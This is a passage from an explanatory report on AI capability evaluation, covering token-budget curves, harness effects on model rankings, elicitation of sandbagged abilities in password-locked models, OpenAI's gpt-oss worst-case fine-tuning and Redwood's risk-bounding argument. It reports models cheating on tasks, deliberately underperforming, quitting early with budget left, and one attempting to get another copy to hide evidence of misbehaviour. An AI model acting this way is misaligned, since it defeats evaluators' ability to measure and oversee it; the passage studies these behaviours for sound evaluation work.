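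The June study split progress between generations into three parts. Newer models could solve more tasks at least some of the time on every benchmark in this analysis, and they solved them more consistently on all but HealthBench. On four of the six benchmarks, they also used fewer tokens on tasks they could solve. This reduction has the opposite effect from the other two changes, since a model that uses fewer tokens loses less to a cap, but it was smaller and less consistent than they were.

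Newer models clearly gained more per tenfold increase in tokens on the hacking exercises, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, but there was little sign of this on the other three benchmarks. AISI also notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test. The effect is strongest in hacking, where progress looks faster when models get more tokens. The trend in AISI's time horizons over the past year is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with the 2.5 million allowed in its capped series.

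### From 10 to 100 million tokens on a simulated network

An attack on The Last Ones, the company network in the June study, has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no observed plateau. The operator needed no particular technical skill to get this gain, only the money for more tokens.

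The 59% is a relative increase. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it averaged 16 steps with up to 100 million. Better models made a larger difference than bigger budgets. GPT-4o, the oldest model, averaged only 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens.

Claude Mythos Preview then became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model that AISI tested finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have reported that none of them could.

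In the June study, two of the five models on this network had levelled off under the study's 1-point convention. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to be stuck, while a newer version of Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. A flat curve can mean that the model has reached its limit or that the test has few steps left to measure, and the height of the curve usually shows which.

### Reading three answers from one curve

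Suppose evaluators test an invented model many times on breaking into a particular server, with a cap of 100 million tokens. The last column shows the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. The security company Irregular proposed this measure.

| Token limit | Attempts that succeed | Average cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | $0.28 | $28 |
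| 3 million | 6% | $0.82 | $14 |
| 10 million | 25% | $2.50 | $10 |
| 30 million | 36% | $6.30 | $18 |
| 50 million | 39% | $9.80 | $25 |
| 100 million | 42% | $18.10 | $43 |

If the ordinary product stops after 3 million tokens, the default score is 6%. The ceiling for a single attempt is 42%, but the last doubling still added 3 points, so g is about 10 points per tenfold increase. The evaluators should therefore report the ceiling as "at least 42%".

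An attacker with $10 could buy one attempt at the 50-million limit and succeed 39% of the time. Four attempts at the 10-million limit cost the same on average. Each succeeds 25% of the time, so if they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. The attacker is therefore more dangerous than the single-attempt ceiling suggests, and neither the default nor the ceiling would show this. The calculation needs a curve for one task, because a success rate averaged over many tasks can't be compounded this way.

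AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* also found that cost per success on difficult hacking tasks falls and then rises as the limit increases. Almost no runs succeed when the limit is very low, and when it is very high the evaluator keeps paying for runs that went wrong much earlier.

### The cost of long runs

Anyone who measures a ceiling with 50 million tokens can publish the curve up to that limit at almost no extra cost, because the scores at lower budgets come from the same runs. But those runs are expensive compared with a default test. AISI paid about $10 for an average run with that limit, so five runs at each of 71 exercises would cost about $3,550 per model, and most evaluators have more than one test to run.

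Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rising computing costs are already putting pressure on testers of leading models and that some get less time before release than they used to. AISI is trying to forecast high-budget results from cheaper runs, which would help a great deal if it works.

When the low-budget scores come from long runs, the left side of the curve may understate what the model would do with a small budget. METR points out that someone who expects to work for a day plans differently from someone who expects to work for a week. A model that knows it has 1 million tokens might likewise submit something sooner than one that knows it has 30 million. METR says it is unclear how large this effect is in practice.

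### Curves that don't level off

AISI found that success in its hacking tests rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. If that continues, there is no natural place to stop, and each further gain of that size requires doubling the budget again. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr writes that METR's researchers expected the curve on a set of machine-learning tasks to bend, but it never quite did, even after they collected more data. The post suggests letting a model work until its performance levels off or, for those who care about cost, until it has spent more than a person would charge for the same job. The second rule always gives an end point, but the measured ceiling then depends on wages.

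That straight line shows performance across separate attempts. Within single attempts at the same tasks, performance usually leveled off, so the shape of a curve depends on how the model uses its tokens as well as on how many it has.

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, measured this on 14 open-ended tasks, such as packing puzzles and speeding up code. They compared solutions in pairs and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Independent attempts provide a yardstick for these ratings. If one side keeps the best of n attempts and the other the best of m, the odds that the first side has the better solution are n to m. Ten times as many attempts are therefore worth exactly 400 points on any task.

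Several agents beat this rate early in a long session, but all of them fell below it by the largest budgets. Once an agent falls below it, starting a new session is a better use of tokens than continuing. On one packing puzzle, dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions beat a single long session by 264 points, which means it produced the better solution about four times in five. It beat ten short sessions by 355 points.

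A flat curve can understate what models are able to do. On HealthBench, longer runs didn't improve the pass rate, but when McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten runs and counted the best one, the pass rate rose from 50% to 78%. Only someone able to pick out the best of the ten answers would benefit from that gain.

### Knowing when an answer is right

On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit answers added 25.2 points to its score when it was told whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it wasn't. That feedback is realistic for hacking and well-tested code, but not for a medical question or an unsolved research problem.

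Even the curve without feedback depends on the answer key. The scoring rule credits a run from its first correct submission onwards, even if the model later replaces that answer with a wrong one, so the curve can never go down. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks but did not change on SWE-Bench Pro. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

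A customer who sees only the final answer should therefore want a curve based on final answers, which might well slope downwards in places.

### What a token axis leaves out

Tokens measure only one kind of effort. Giving a model a debugger, fine-tuning it or removing its refusals puts it on a different curve rather than moving it along the same one. For example, GPT-6 Astra was run on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses and scored higher with the one that used fewer tokens.

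Giving agents more information can even reverse the effect of a larger budget. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents estimated redshifts, which astronomers use to work out galaxies' distances. The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average. Without extra information, a larger budget lowered the mean score from −0.43 to −0.71, apparently because the agents pursued a wrong approach further. When agents had a description of the interface, the larger budget raised the mean score from −0.61 to −0.38. With the full protocol, every run matched the reference result and the budget made no difference.

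Training also changes the curve. *Budget Internalization* (2026) trained small models under a fixed limit on response length, with no reward for attempts that hit the limit before reaching an answer. This improved accuracy within the limit but reduced how much the models gained from a larger budget. A developer who knew an evaluator's usual budget could use such training to raise the score at that budget, which is a good reason to test at several budgets.

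Evaluators who publish curves still need most of the labels in a paired record, because each combination of model version, safeguards, harness and tools has its own curve. For Marten 3, they could draw one curve for the public release with the plain harness and another for the research version with the custom harness. The rise along each curve would show the effect of the extra tokens, and the distance between the curves at 20 million tokens would show the combined effect of the other changes. The original record combined both effects in a single gap of 25 points.

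## Does the setup change which lab's model ranks first?

Moving every model to a better setup can put a different lab first if some models gain more than others. If they all gain about the same amount, every score can rise without changing the order, as long as evaluators test all the models in the same setup.

One way to write this is to split the score of model m in harness h into three parts:

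score(m, h) = ability(m) + boost(h) + fit(m, h)

The boost is the average amount a harness adds to models' scores, and the fit is the extra amount a particular model gains or loses in that harness. If two models use the same harness, the boost cancels out of the difference between their scores, so only the fit can change their order. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate version of this decomposition and points out that the boost cancels only when the models are tested under the same conditions. If one lab uses a better harness than its rival, the difference in boost becomes part of its lead.

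Suppose two labs' models, Heron and Plover, take a test of 400 tasks:

| | Default | Elicited ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Heron | 48% | 66% |
| Plover | 55% | 70% |

Plover leads in both columns. But if Heron's maker reports Heron's ceiling beside Plover's default, as happened in some past launch charts, Heron leads by 11 points. A lab can make its model appear to beat a better one whenever its model's elicitation gap (here 18 points) is larger than its deficit in default scores (here 7).

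Confidence intervals don't help identify the unfair comparison, which ranks the wrong model first. If we treat the runs as independent, the 95% interval for Heron's false lead is about 4 to 18 points, so the lead looks solid. Plover's lead at the ceiling is less clear, at 4 points with an interval from −2 to 10.

*Zero2Repo* (2026), which tests models on building software from scratch, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 15 of 17 tasks in one harness and 12 in another, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 14 and 11. Astra leads by one task if we compare the two higher scores or the two lower ones, but Opus leads by two if we compare its higher score with Astra's lower one. Each score comes from a single run, so Astra's one-task lead may be due to chance.

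The same reasoning weakens an argument in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). Adding a search tool raised scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points across models, enough to reverse the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The paper cites this as a sign that models respond differently to harnesses. But when the gains are that similar, the order can reverse only if just one of the models gets the tool or if the two were nearly tied without it.

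### Experiments that change only the harness

In several 2026 experiments, researchers kept the model fixed and swapped the harness. Most swaps changed the average success rate by only a few percentage points.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, with one run per task in each harness. Qwen scored between 48% and 50%, and MiniMax between 38% and 46%. The largest gap between harnesses was 8 percentage points, between Goose and OpenCode with MiniMax. Its 95% interval runs from 0 to 18 points, so the effect could be negligible or large. The paper's failure breakdown also shows up to two fewer solved tasks than its table of success rates, a difference of up to four percentage points.

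Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. That ratio is probably too high. Goose's total for Qwen averages roughly 750 tokens per turn, which seems too few to hold the instructions and growing history that a harness normally resends each turn. Vats and Golev acknowledge that differences in how the harnesses count tokens may contribute to the gap.

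*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared the model makers' own harnesses with a neutral one on 80 private programming tasks, mostly with two runs each. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in the neutral one, a difference of −1.25 points (95% interval −10.0 to +7.5). GPT-5.5 scored 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in the neutral one, a difference of +1.25 points (−4.4 to +6.9).

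For Opus, the small average difference combines opposite results on two kinds of task. With Anthropic's harness, it did 9.0 points worse on 61 tasks in existing code repositories (interval 0.8 to 17.2) and 23.7 points better on 19 contest problems (2.6 to 44.7). Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data. His selection of the 80 tasks also overrepresented those on which Opus and GPT-5.5 had different results when each ran in its maker's harness.

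If the pattern holds, the choice of harness changes which lab's model ranks first. On the repository tasks, GPT-5.5 leads Opus by 4.1 points when each model uses its maker's harness, but Opus leads by 6.5 points when both use the neutral one. Arjmandi gives no uncertainty intervals for these comparisons.

The best-controlled of these experiments, *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), ran seven models through three harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) on SWE-bench Verified. It also repeated many of the combinations to measure how much results vary between identical runs. On the 45 hardest tasks, an exact rerun changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%.

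Four of the models also ran on 445 easier tasks. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses, the 90% interval ruled out a difference of more than 5 points. But OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it stopped when a response hit the length limit, while Claude Code prompted the model to continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks (90% interval 7 to 23), but by less than 2 on the larger set. The most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest with some models and three to four times as much with another.

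Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first in all three harnesses, solving 36 to 38 of the 45 hardest tasks, while no other company's model solved more than 27. The order was less stable among models with closer scores. HY4-Preview led DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in mini-SWE-agent, averaging 25 tasks to 20.5, but trailed it in OpenCode, 22.5 to 27. Forty-five tasks are too few to settle their order.

Liu and Han also found that giving every model internet access favored some labs. In early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the published solution in 312 of 439 attempts, while the Claude models did so in 4 of 445. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the internet.

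### Comparisons in which the order changed

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, found much larger effects. They ran five models in four shared harnesses on three benchmarks, and added Anthropic's and OpenAI's own harnesses for those companies' models. These are the results for two of the models on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4:

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Leader |
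|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | Claude by 7.9 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | GPT by 12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | GPT by 17.5 |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% | GPT by 30.2 |
| Each maker's own | 49.2% | 55.6% | GPT by 6.3 |
| Best result for each | 57.1% | 60.3% | GPT by 3.2 |

Li and colleagues counted one run per task and gave no confidence intervals. If we treat the runs as independent, the margin of error on each lead is about 17 points. GPT-6 Astra's lead in PI is well beyond what chance would explain, but Claude's lead in OpenHands could be due to chance. The gap between the models changes by 38 points between those two harnesses, with a margin of error of about 24, so that change is also unlikely to be due to chance. The table therefore shows that the harness matters more to one model than to the other, but it doesn't establish that Claude is ahead in any harness.

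Better evidence that the order can reverse comes from a revised version of an older test. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists several models both in their makers' harnesses and in a shared one, Terminus 2:

| Model | Maker's own harness | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.3% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.1% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.1% | 70.7% |

The order reverses completely. This table has no error margins, and the main leaderboard on the same page lists slightly lower scores for Gemini, 65.8% and 65.6%. But if the margins here are similar to those on that leaderboard, mostly 2 to 3 points, then GPT-5.4's lead over Gemini in the makers' harnesses and Gemini's lead over GPT-5.4 in Terminus 2 are both too large to be due to chance, whichever Gemini scores we use.

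For another pair, the leaderboard does give margins. Gemini 3 Pro leads Claude Opus 4.7 by 7.8 points in Terminus 2, and Opus leads by 3.1 in the makers' harnesses. If two independent scores have margins a and b, the margin on their difference is

√(a² + b²)

This gives about 3.7 points for the first lead and 3.9 for the second, so only Gemini's lead is clear.

Hardy and colleagues tried to measure how common such changes are. Using nearly 30,000 agent runs on nine benchmarks, they estimated how well two harnesses would agree on the ranking of the same models, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The estimates ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. They are rough because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from almost 0 to 0.58. Hardy and colleagues also calculated that adding unlimited tasks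 would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.10 on the same scale, because more tasks provide no information about how the models would do in a different harness.

It is unclear whether the strongest models, which compete for first place, depend less on the harness. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compared models across seven harnesses and found that those with higher average scores varied less under one success measure (a correlation of −0.73), but not when only full marks counted as success (+0.16).

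### Machine limits and repaired tasks

Anthropic ran one model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings, from strict enforcement of each task's memory and processor allowance to no limit, and its score moved by 6 points. Raising the limits to three times the allowance cut the share of tasks lost to infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% but did not detectably change the score, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Loosening the limits further raised the score by almost 4 points, as the model began to succeed with methods that needed more memory. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points.

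Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction with its other models, though the size varied, and it hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models. The experiment therefore shows that changing the machine can change scores, but only suggests that it can change rankings. A change in rankings is plausible because tight limits penalize a model that starts by installing large software packages more than one that writes lean code. Anthropic advises readers to doubt leads of less than 3 points unless the test configurations are documented and matched.

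There is also evidence that scores can shift a lot while the order barely changes. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench repaired 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, including eight with resource limits too tight for at least one valid solution, according to its maintainers' release note (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Buchanan, Linderman and Re report in *Benchmarks as Software* that scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 agents, but the old and new rankings correlated at 0.958.

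The top-ranked model can still change when the correlation is that high. Snorkel AI compares the two versions on 14 combinations of model and harness, and GPT-5.4 led on the old version while GPT-5.3-Codex led on the new one. The repairs also changed which harness gave Claude Opus 4.6 the higher score. On version 2.0, it scored 62.9% in Terminus 2 and 58.0% in Claude Code, but on version 2.1 it scored 63.8% in Terminus 2 and 70.1% in Claude Code.

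### When a better setup makes a large difference

Large gains usually appear when the weaker setup kept the model from using an ability it already had. The official ARC-AGI-3 harness held GPT-5.6 Sol back in this way by discarding its reasoning after every move. A poor adapter between the harness and the benchmark can have the same effect. Liu and Han cite an earlier comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

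Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, studied tight memory limits more carefully, testing a Qwen model on 169 software tasks with a context window of only about 20,000 tokens. The basic harness kept every command and result in full and ended the run when the window was full. The improved harness shortened older results and warned the model when it repeated itself. The model completely solved 43 tasks with the basic harness and 72 with the improved one. With a window of about 262,000 tokens, the gap nearly disappeared because the basic harness had enough room.

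Whether a model completes a task can also depend on whether the harness reports errors in a usable form. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, Kimi K3 was moving text in an image when it wrote a command that made the image editor hang. PI has no default time limit on commands, so the run stalled until its 40 minutes ran out. In openJiuwen, the command timed out after five minutes, and Kimi diagnosed the problem and finished the task. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on more than half of its commands in PI, which may help explain why it did so well there.

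The room for improvement is also large when a model can test its work repeatedly but tends to stop early. In experiments from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had to work out what a hidden judge of poems liked, with a limited budget of ratings. Results improved when the prompt said near-perfect scores were possible and gave some general advice on searching. They also improved when a fresh agent took over each time the current one submitted. Together, the two changes roughly doubled the score at every budget. Telling the agent to keep working was less effective. In 13 of 15 such runs at the largest budget, it said it had run out of useful ideas, although on average these runs had more than half their ratings left.

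The same encouragement raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.133 to 0.412, a bigger increase than for Opus, so adding it would have changed the gap between the two labs' models. But the prompt also revealed that very high scores were achievable, which someone working on a new problem wouldn't know.

A lab's training can also make a model dependent on the lab's harness. Liu and Han mention a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another.

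### What a fair comparison between labs needs

To find out which model is better, evaluators need to test each one with the same harness, tools, token budget, number of attempts, machine limits and internet access. Reasoning settings are harder to match, because two companies' "high" settings may allow different amounts of reasoning. Since a harness may suit one lab's model better than another's, evaluators should use several and publish the results for each. If the top model differs between harnesses, there is no single ranking to report.

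Machine limits are the easiest of these to deal with. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench followed Anthropic's method of running the tasks with plenty of spare resources and then choosing limits that don't affect the score. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely or never reach.

A comparison of labs' complete systems should let each lab use its best harness within the same cost limit. That limit can change which lab ranks first. Suppose Heron's 66% costs $6 per task and Plover's 70% costs $20. With a limit of $10, Plover might reach only 62%, and Heron would be ahead. But spending more doesn't always raise the score. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 60.3% in PI at $4.66 per task and 52.4% in DeepSeek Harness at $19.94.

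The labs should also choose their harnesses on separate tasks before the final test. Otherwise, a lab that tries ten harnesses and keeps the highest score has an advantage, by chance alone, over one that tries two. The "best result for each" row in the Terminal-Bench 4 table has this bias because it uses the same runs to choose the harness and to score it.

Both kinds of comparison need an interval for the difference between the models, and at least one rerun. In Liu and Han's first runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second runs, mini-SWE-agent was a statistically significant 3.4 points behind OpenCode. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

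Leaderboards can name the harness in every row, as Epoch AI does for Terminal-Bench. When a lab has no matched score for a rival, it can run the rival's model in its own harness and in the rival's, and report both results. If the lab's own model leads in only one comparison, readers can see that the lead depends on the harness.

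## Can a ceiling be measured?

An elicited ceiling is a lower bound on a model's true maximum. One genuine success is enough to show that the model can do a task, but a model might still succeed on the next attempt or with a better harness, however often it has failed. Someone who claims that a model is safe, though, needs an upper bound on what an attacker could get it to do.

More attempts help less than one might expect. Suppose evaluators have a model try to break into a particular server 100 times, and it fails every time. If the attempts are independent, the highest success rate p that would still produce n failures in a row 5% of the time is

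p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 failures this is about 3%. An attacker who also made 100 attempts, each with a 3% chance, would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. The evaluators' 100 failures therefore can't rule out a model that nearly always succeeds for an attacker who tries as many times as they did. To show with the same confidence that an attacker making 100 attempts would succeed less than 5% of the time, the evaluators would need about 5,800 failures in a row.

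Even 5,800 failures would apply only to the setup that produced them, since the formula does not account for tools and prompts that nobody tried. OpenAI acknowledges this limit in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a passage in which OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" and promises to reassess its tests as techniques improve.

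### Testing elicitation on models with a known hidden ability

Evaluators normally can't check how close they came to a model's maximum, because nobody knows what that maximum is. Researchers can get around this by building a model with a hidden ability that they know how to switch on. Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Elicitation Game* with password-locked models, the kind METR suggests for checking an elicitation procedure. They tried to recover the full ability without the password, comparing prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes the signals inside a model while it runs. They also built a version that was harder to unlock, using circuit-breaking, which reroutes those signals.

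On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability from both kinds of model, while steering failed. When the circuit-broken models had to write code, only fine-tuning worked. Combining methods seemed to help. The paper recommends fine-tuning whenever evaluators have the access to do it.

Later experiments have changed this ranking. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, steered models by setting an internal signal to the value it has when the model answers honestly, rather than pushing it in some direction. On eleven password-locked models of their own, this closed 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked scores, about as much as fine-tuning did. On three of the models released with *The Elicitation Game*, it closed 99%, 94% and 44% of the gap. An evaluator who relied on the 2025 steering methods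 would have badly underestimated the first two.

Circuit-broken models still resisted the new method. The method also needs examples of the model behaving honestly, which Le and colleagues could get from the locked models by using the password. An evaluator who suspects a real model of hiding something may have no such examples. Le and colleagues adopt the view that editing a model's internals gives an upper-bound estimate of its abilities, but their own 44% result counts against this, because that edit missed more than half of an ability known to be there.

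Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tested several methods on Mistral models built in the same two ways. These are the accuracies they recovered:

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
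| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Training adjustments to selected parts of the network | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

Each of three methods scores highest in at least one column. An evaluator who followed the 2025 advice and fine-tuned all the weights of the first model would have reported a ceiling of 28%, even though putting five examples in the prompt was enough to reach 58%. The fine-tuning used few training examples and its results varied widely between runs, so a larger effort might have done better, but the evaluator could not have known that from the 28% score.

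The choice of training examples also matters. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team built models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to identify them. Prompting was unreliable. Training on a single correct answer from the test in question restored full performance in every underperforming model, but training on tasks where the model wasn't holding back did not. Training on the single answer sometimes also improved models that weren't underperforming on purpose. That is no problem when measuring a ceiling, but it made the deliberate underperformers hard to identify. Even when it could use training, the second team classified only two of five models correctly.

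All these experiments use artificial cases, and Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms without being deliberately trained to. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, add that recovering an ability from an easily unlocked model is weak evidence of how the method would perform on a harder one. Failing to recover the ability is also weak evidence about the method if the training destroyed the ability instead of hiding it.

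### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, so it needs to know beforehand what others could turn the model into. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking. Their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), assumes an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The researchers compared the fine-tuned models with the released version and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of danger.

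Fine-tuning raised the model's biology scores considerably, partly because the model stopped refusing. On one set of long questions, the released version scored about zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned version scored above the experts' baseline of roughly 20%. The fine-tuned version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and trailed it on the rest. On outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, the fine-tuned version and o3 scored about the same on average.

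Fine-tuning made little difference to hacking ability. The gain on professional-level competition problems was within the margin of error, and the fine-tuned version stayed three points behind o3. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks unaided. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach the "High" capability threshold.

This was a much more serious attempt to find a ceiling than testing the released version would have been, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fallen short of the maximum because they had limited training data and fairly simple tools. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the two sets of results inconsistently. It presents the biology tests as a test of "upper-bound capabilities" but notes that the scores on the hacking problems "likely represent lower bounds", a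 description that fits both sets of results.

Three outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It declined, for example, to use a best-of-n harness on all the tests, because it expected little further gain. The review had a narrow scope. According to METR (2025), OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and it didn't ask METR whether groups better funded than the assumed attacker could make the model more dangerous.

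METR's main remaining concern was how OpenAI interpreted the scores. OpenAI hadn't published the results that would make a model "High". When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. Readers can therefore see that the fine-tuned model mostly scored below o3, but not how far it was from the "High" threshold. METR described o3 as close to that threshold, since it had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests.

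### Which successes count

A success shows an ability only if the model really did the task. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon therefore depended on how METR treated cheating, which it defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. The estimate was about 11 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) when cheating counted as failure, 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours) when cheating runs were discarded, and over 270 hours when cheating counted as success.

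The upper end of that second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve for the chance of success against the time a task takes a person, then finding where the curve falls to 50%. The upper end is so high because discarding the cheating attempts left no data on several of the long tasks, which are needed to locate that point. METR advises that any estimate above 16 hours is unreliable with its current tasks.

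Counting cheating as failure gives a reasonable lower bound on Sol's ability to do software work honestly. The true figure could be well above 11 hours, since Sol might have been able to solve the tasks it cheated on. Counting cheating as success doesn't give a lower bound, because extracting the hidden source code, as Sol did on one task, doesn't show that it could have produced the answer itself.

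An evaluator worried about hacking might reasonably count the same run as a success, because extracting hidden code is close to what they are testing for. The rule therefore has to follow from the ability the evaluator wants to measure, and it has to be set before elicitation starts. METR thinks that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so someone who keeps adjusting the prompt to raise the score may be getting more cheating instead of more ability.

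Applying the rule also takes judgment. At METR, software and staff flag suspicious runs, then several people check them and decide whether and how to change the score. For Sol, those decisions could change the result by a factor of more than twenty.

### When elicitation can bound risk

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* makes the problem more manageable by narrowing it. A safety claim needs only a limit on what particular attackers, or the model itself, will do in a particular setting, rather than the highest score that any method could ever produce.

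For human attackers, Redwood gives the example of a test team of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists likely to misuse a model. If the testers can't get a dangerous result, the terrorists probably can't either. The testers' score is still a lower bound on the model's true maximum, but it works as an upper bound on what those attackers will achieve. The testers need to make many more attempts than the attackers would, for the reason given in the server example.

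Such a bound goes out of date as people publish better harnesses and training methods. A developer that keeps the weights on secure servers can repeat the tests periodically and restrict the model if the results get worse. After an open release, it can repeat the tests but can't withdraw the model. Redwood Research doubts that any test team could stand in for the entire machine-learning research community. Roughly that whole community has had access to gpt-oss since August 2025. OpenAI's study may have bounded what attackers could do with the methods of that time, but it provides much weaker evidence about later methods.

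The model itself is harder to bound, because it might underperform in the test and do better in real use. Redwood's simplest answer is to show that this is unlikely. Evaluators could check whether the model can think of such a strategy, whether its scores fit the trend from earlier models, and whether it fails more on hard problems than on easy ones. When Redwood published the argument, it thought models couldn't yet hold back selectively on the tasks that mattered.

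Evaluators can no longer rely on models being too naive to understand that they are in a test. METR saw Sol reason about the test environment, and OpenAI told METR about incidents that included an attempt to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehavior. None of this shows that Sol deliberately scored low, and a model that cheats to pass is not trying to look weak.

If evaluators can't rule out deliberate underperformance, they have to train it away. According to Redwood, this works only if a model that would hold back on the test tasks also holds back on the training tasks, holding back lowers its training score, and the training actually removes the behavior.

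The first condition can fail by chance. Suppose evaluators have ten dangerous tasks and randomly pick five for training and five for testing. If a model hides only its ability to conspire with other AI systems, and that task is in the test half, training won't reveal the ability. The auditing game supports this, since training on tasks where the models weren't holding back did not bring out the abilities they were hiding.

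The second condition fails when people can't recognize or demonstrate the model's best work, which can happen well before a model is better than people at everything. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts, so training the agents to copy the experts might make them worse. Human graders will have more trouble meeting this condition as models improve.

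The evidence on the last condition is mixed. Redwood expects a few examples to be enough because "don't hold back" is a simple lesson. The single demonstration in the auditing game fits that prediction, but the poor fine-tuning results in the November 2026 experiments don't. More tests on artificial models would help, but they can only show recovery up to a level researchers have already seen, so they can't reveal an ability that nobody knows how to elicit.

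Elicitation can therefore support an upper bound, but only with an argument about who the attackers are, how long the result will hold and why the model isn't holding back. Redwood doesn't require perfect elicitation, because a safety margin can cover a modest shortfall, but the size of that margin needs good reasons behind it.

### What an honest label has to say

No test can show that a result is a model's maximum capability. Calling it the "highest observed" is accurate, but the report also needs to state the test conditions. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers publish their results as lower bounds and disclose how they got them, so that others know what nobody tested.

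For the invented model Marten 3, the label could read:

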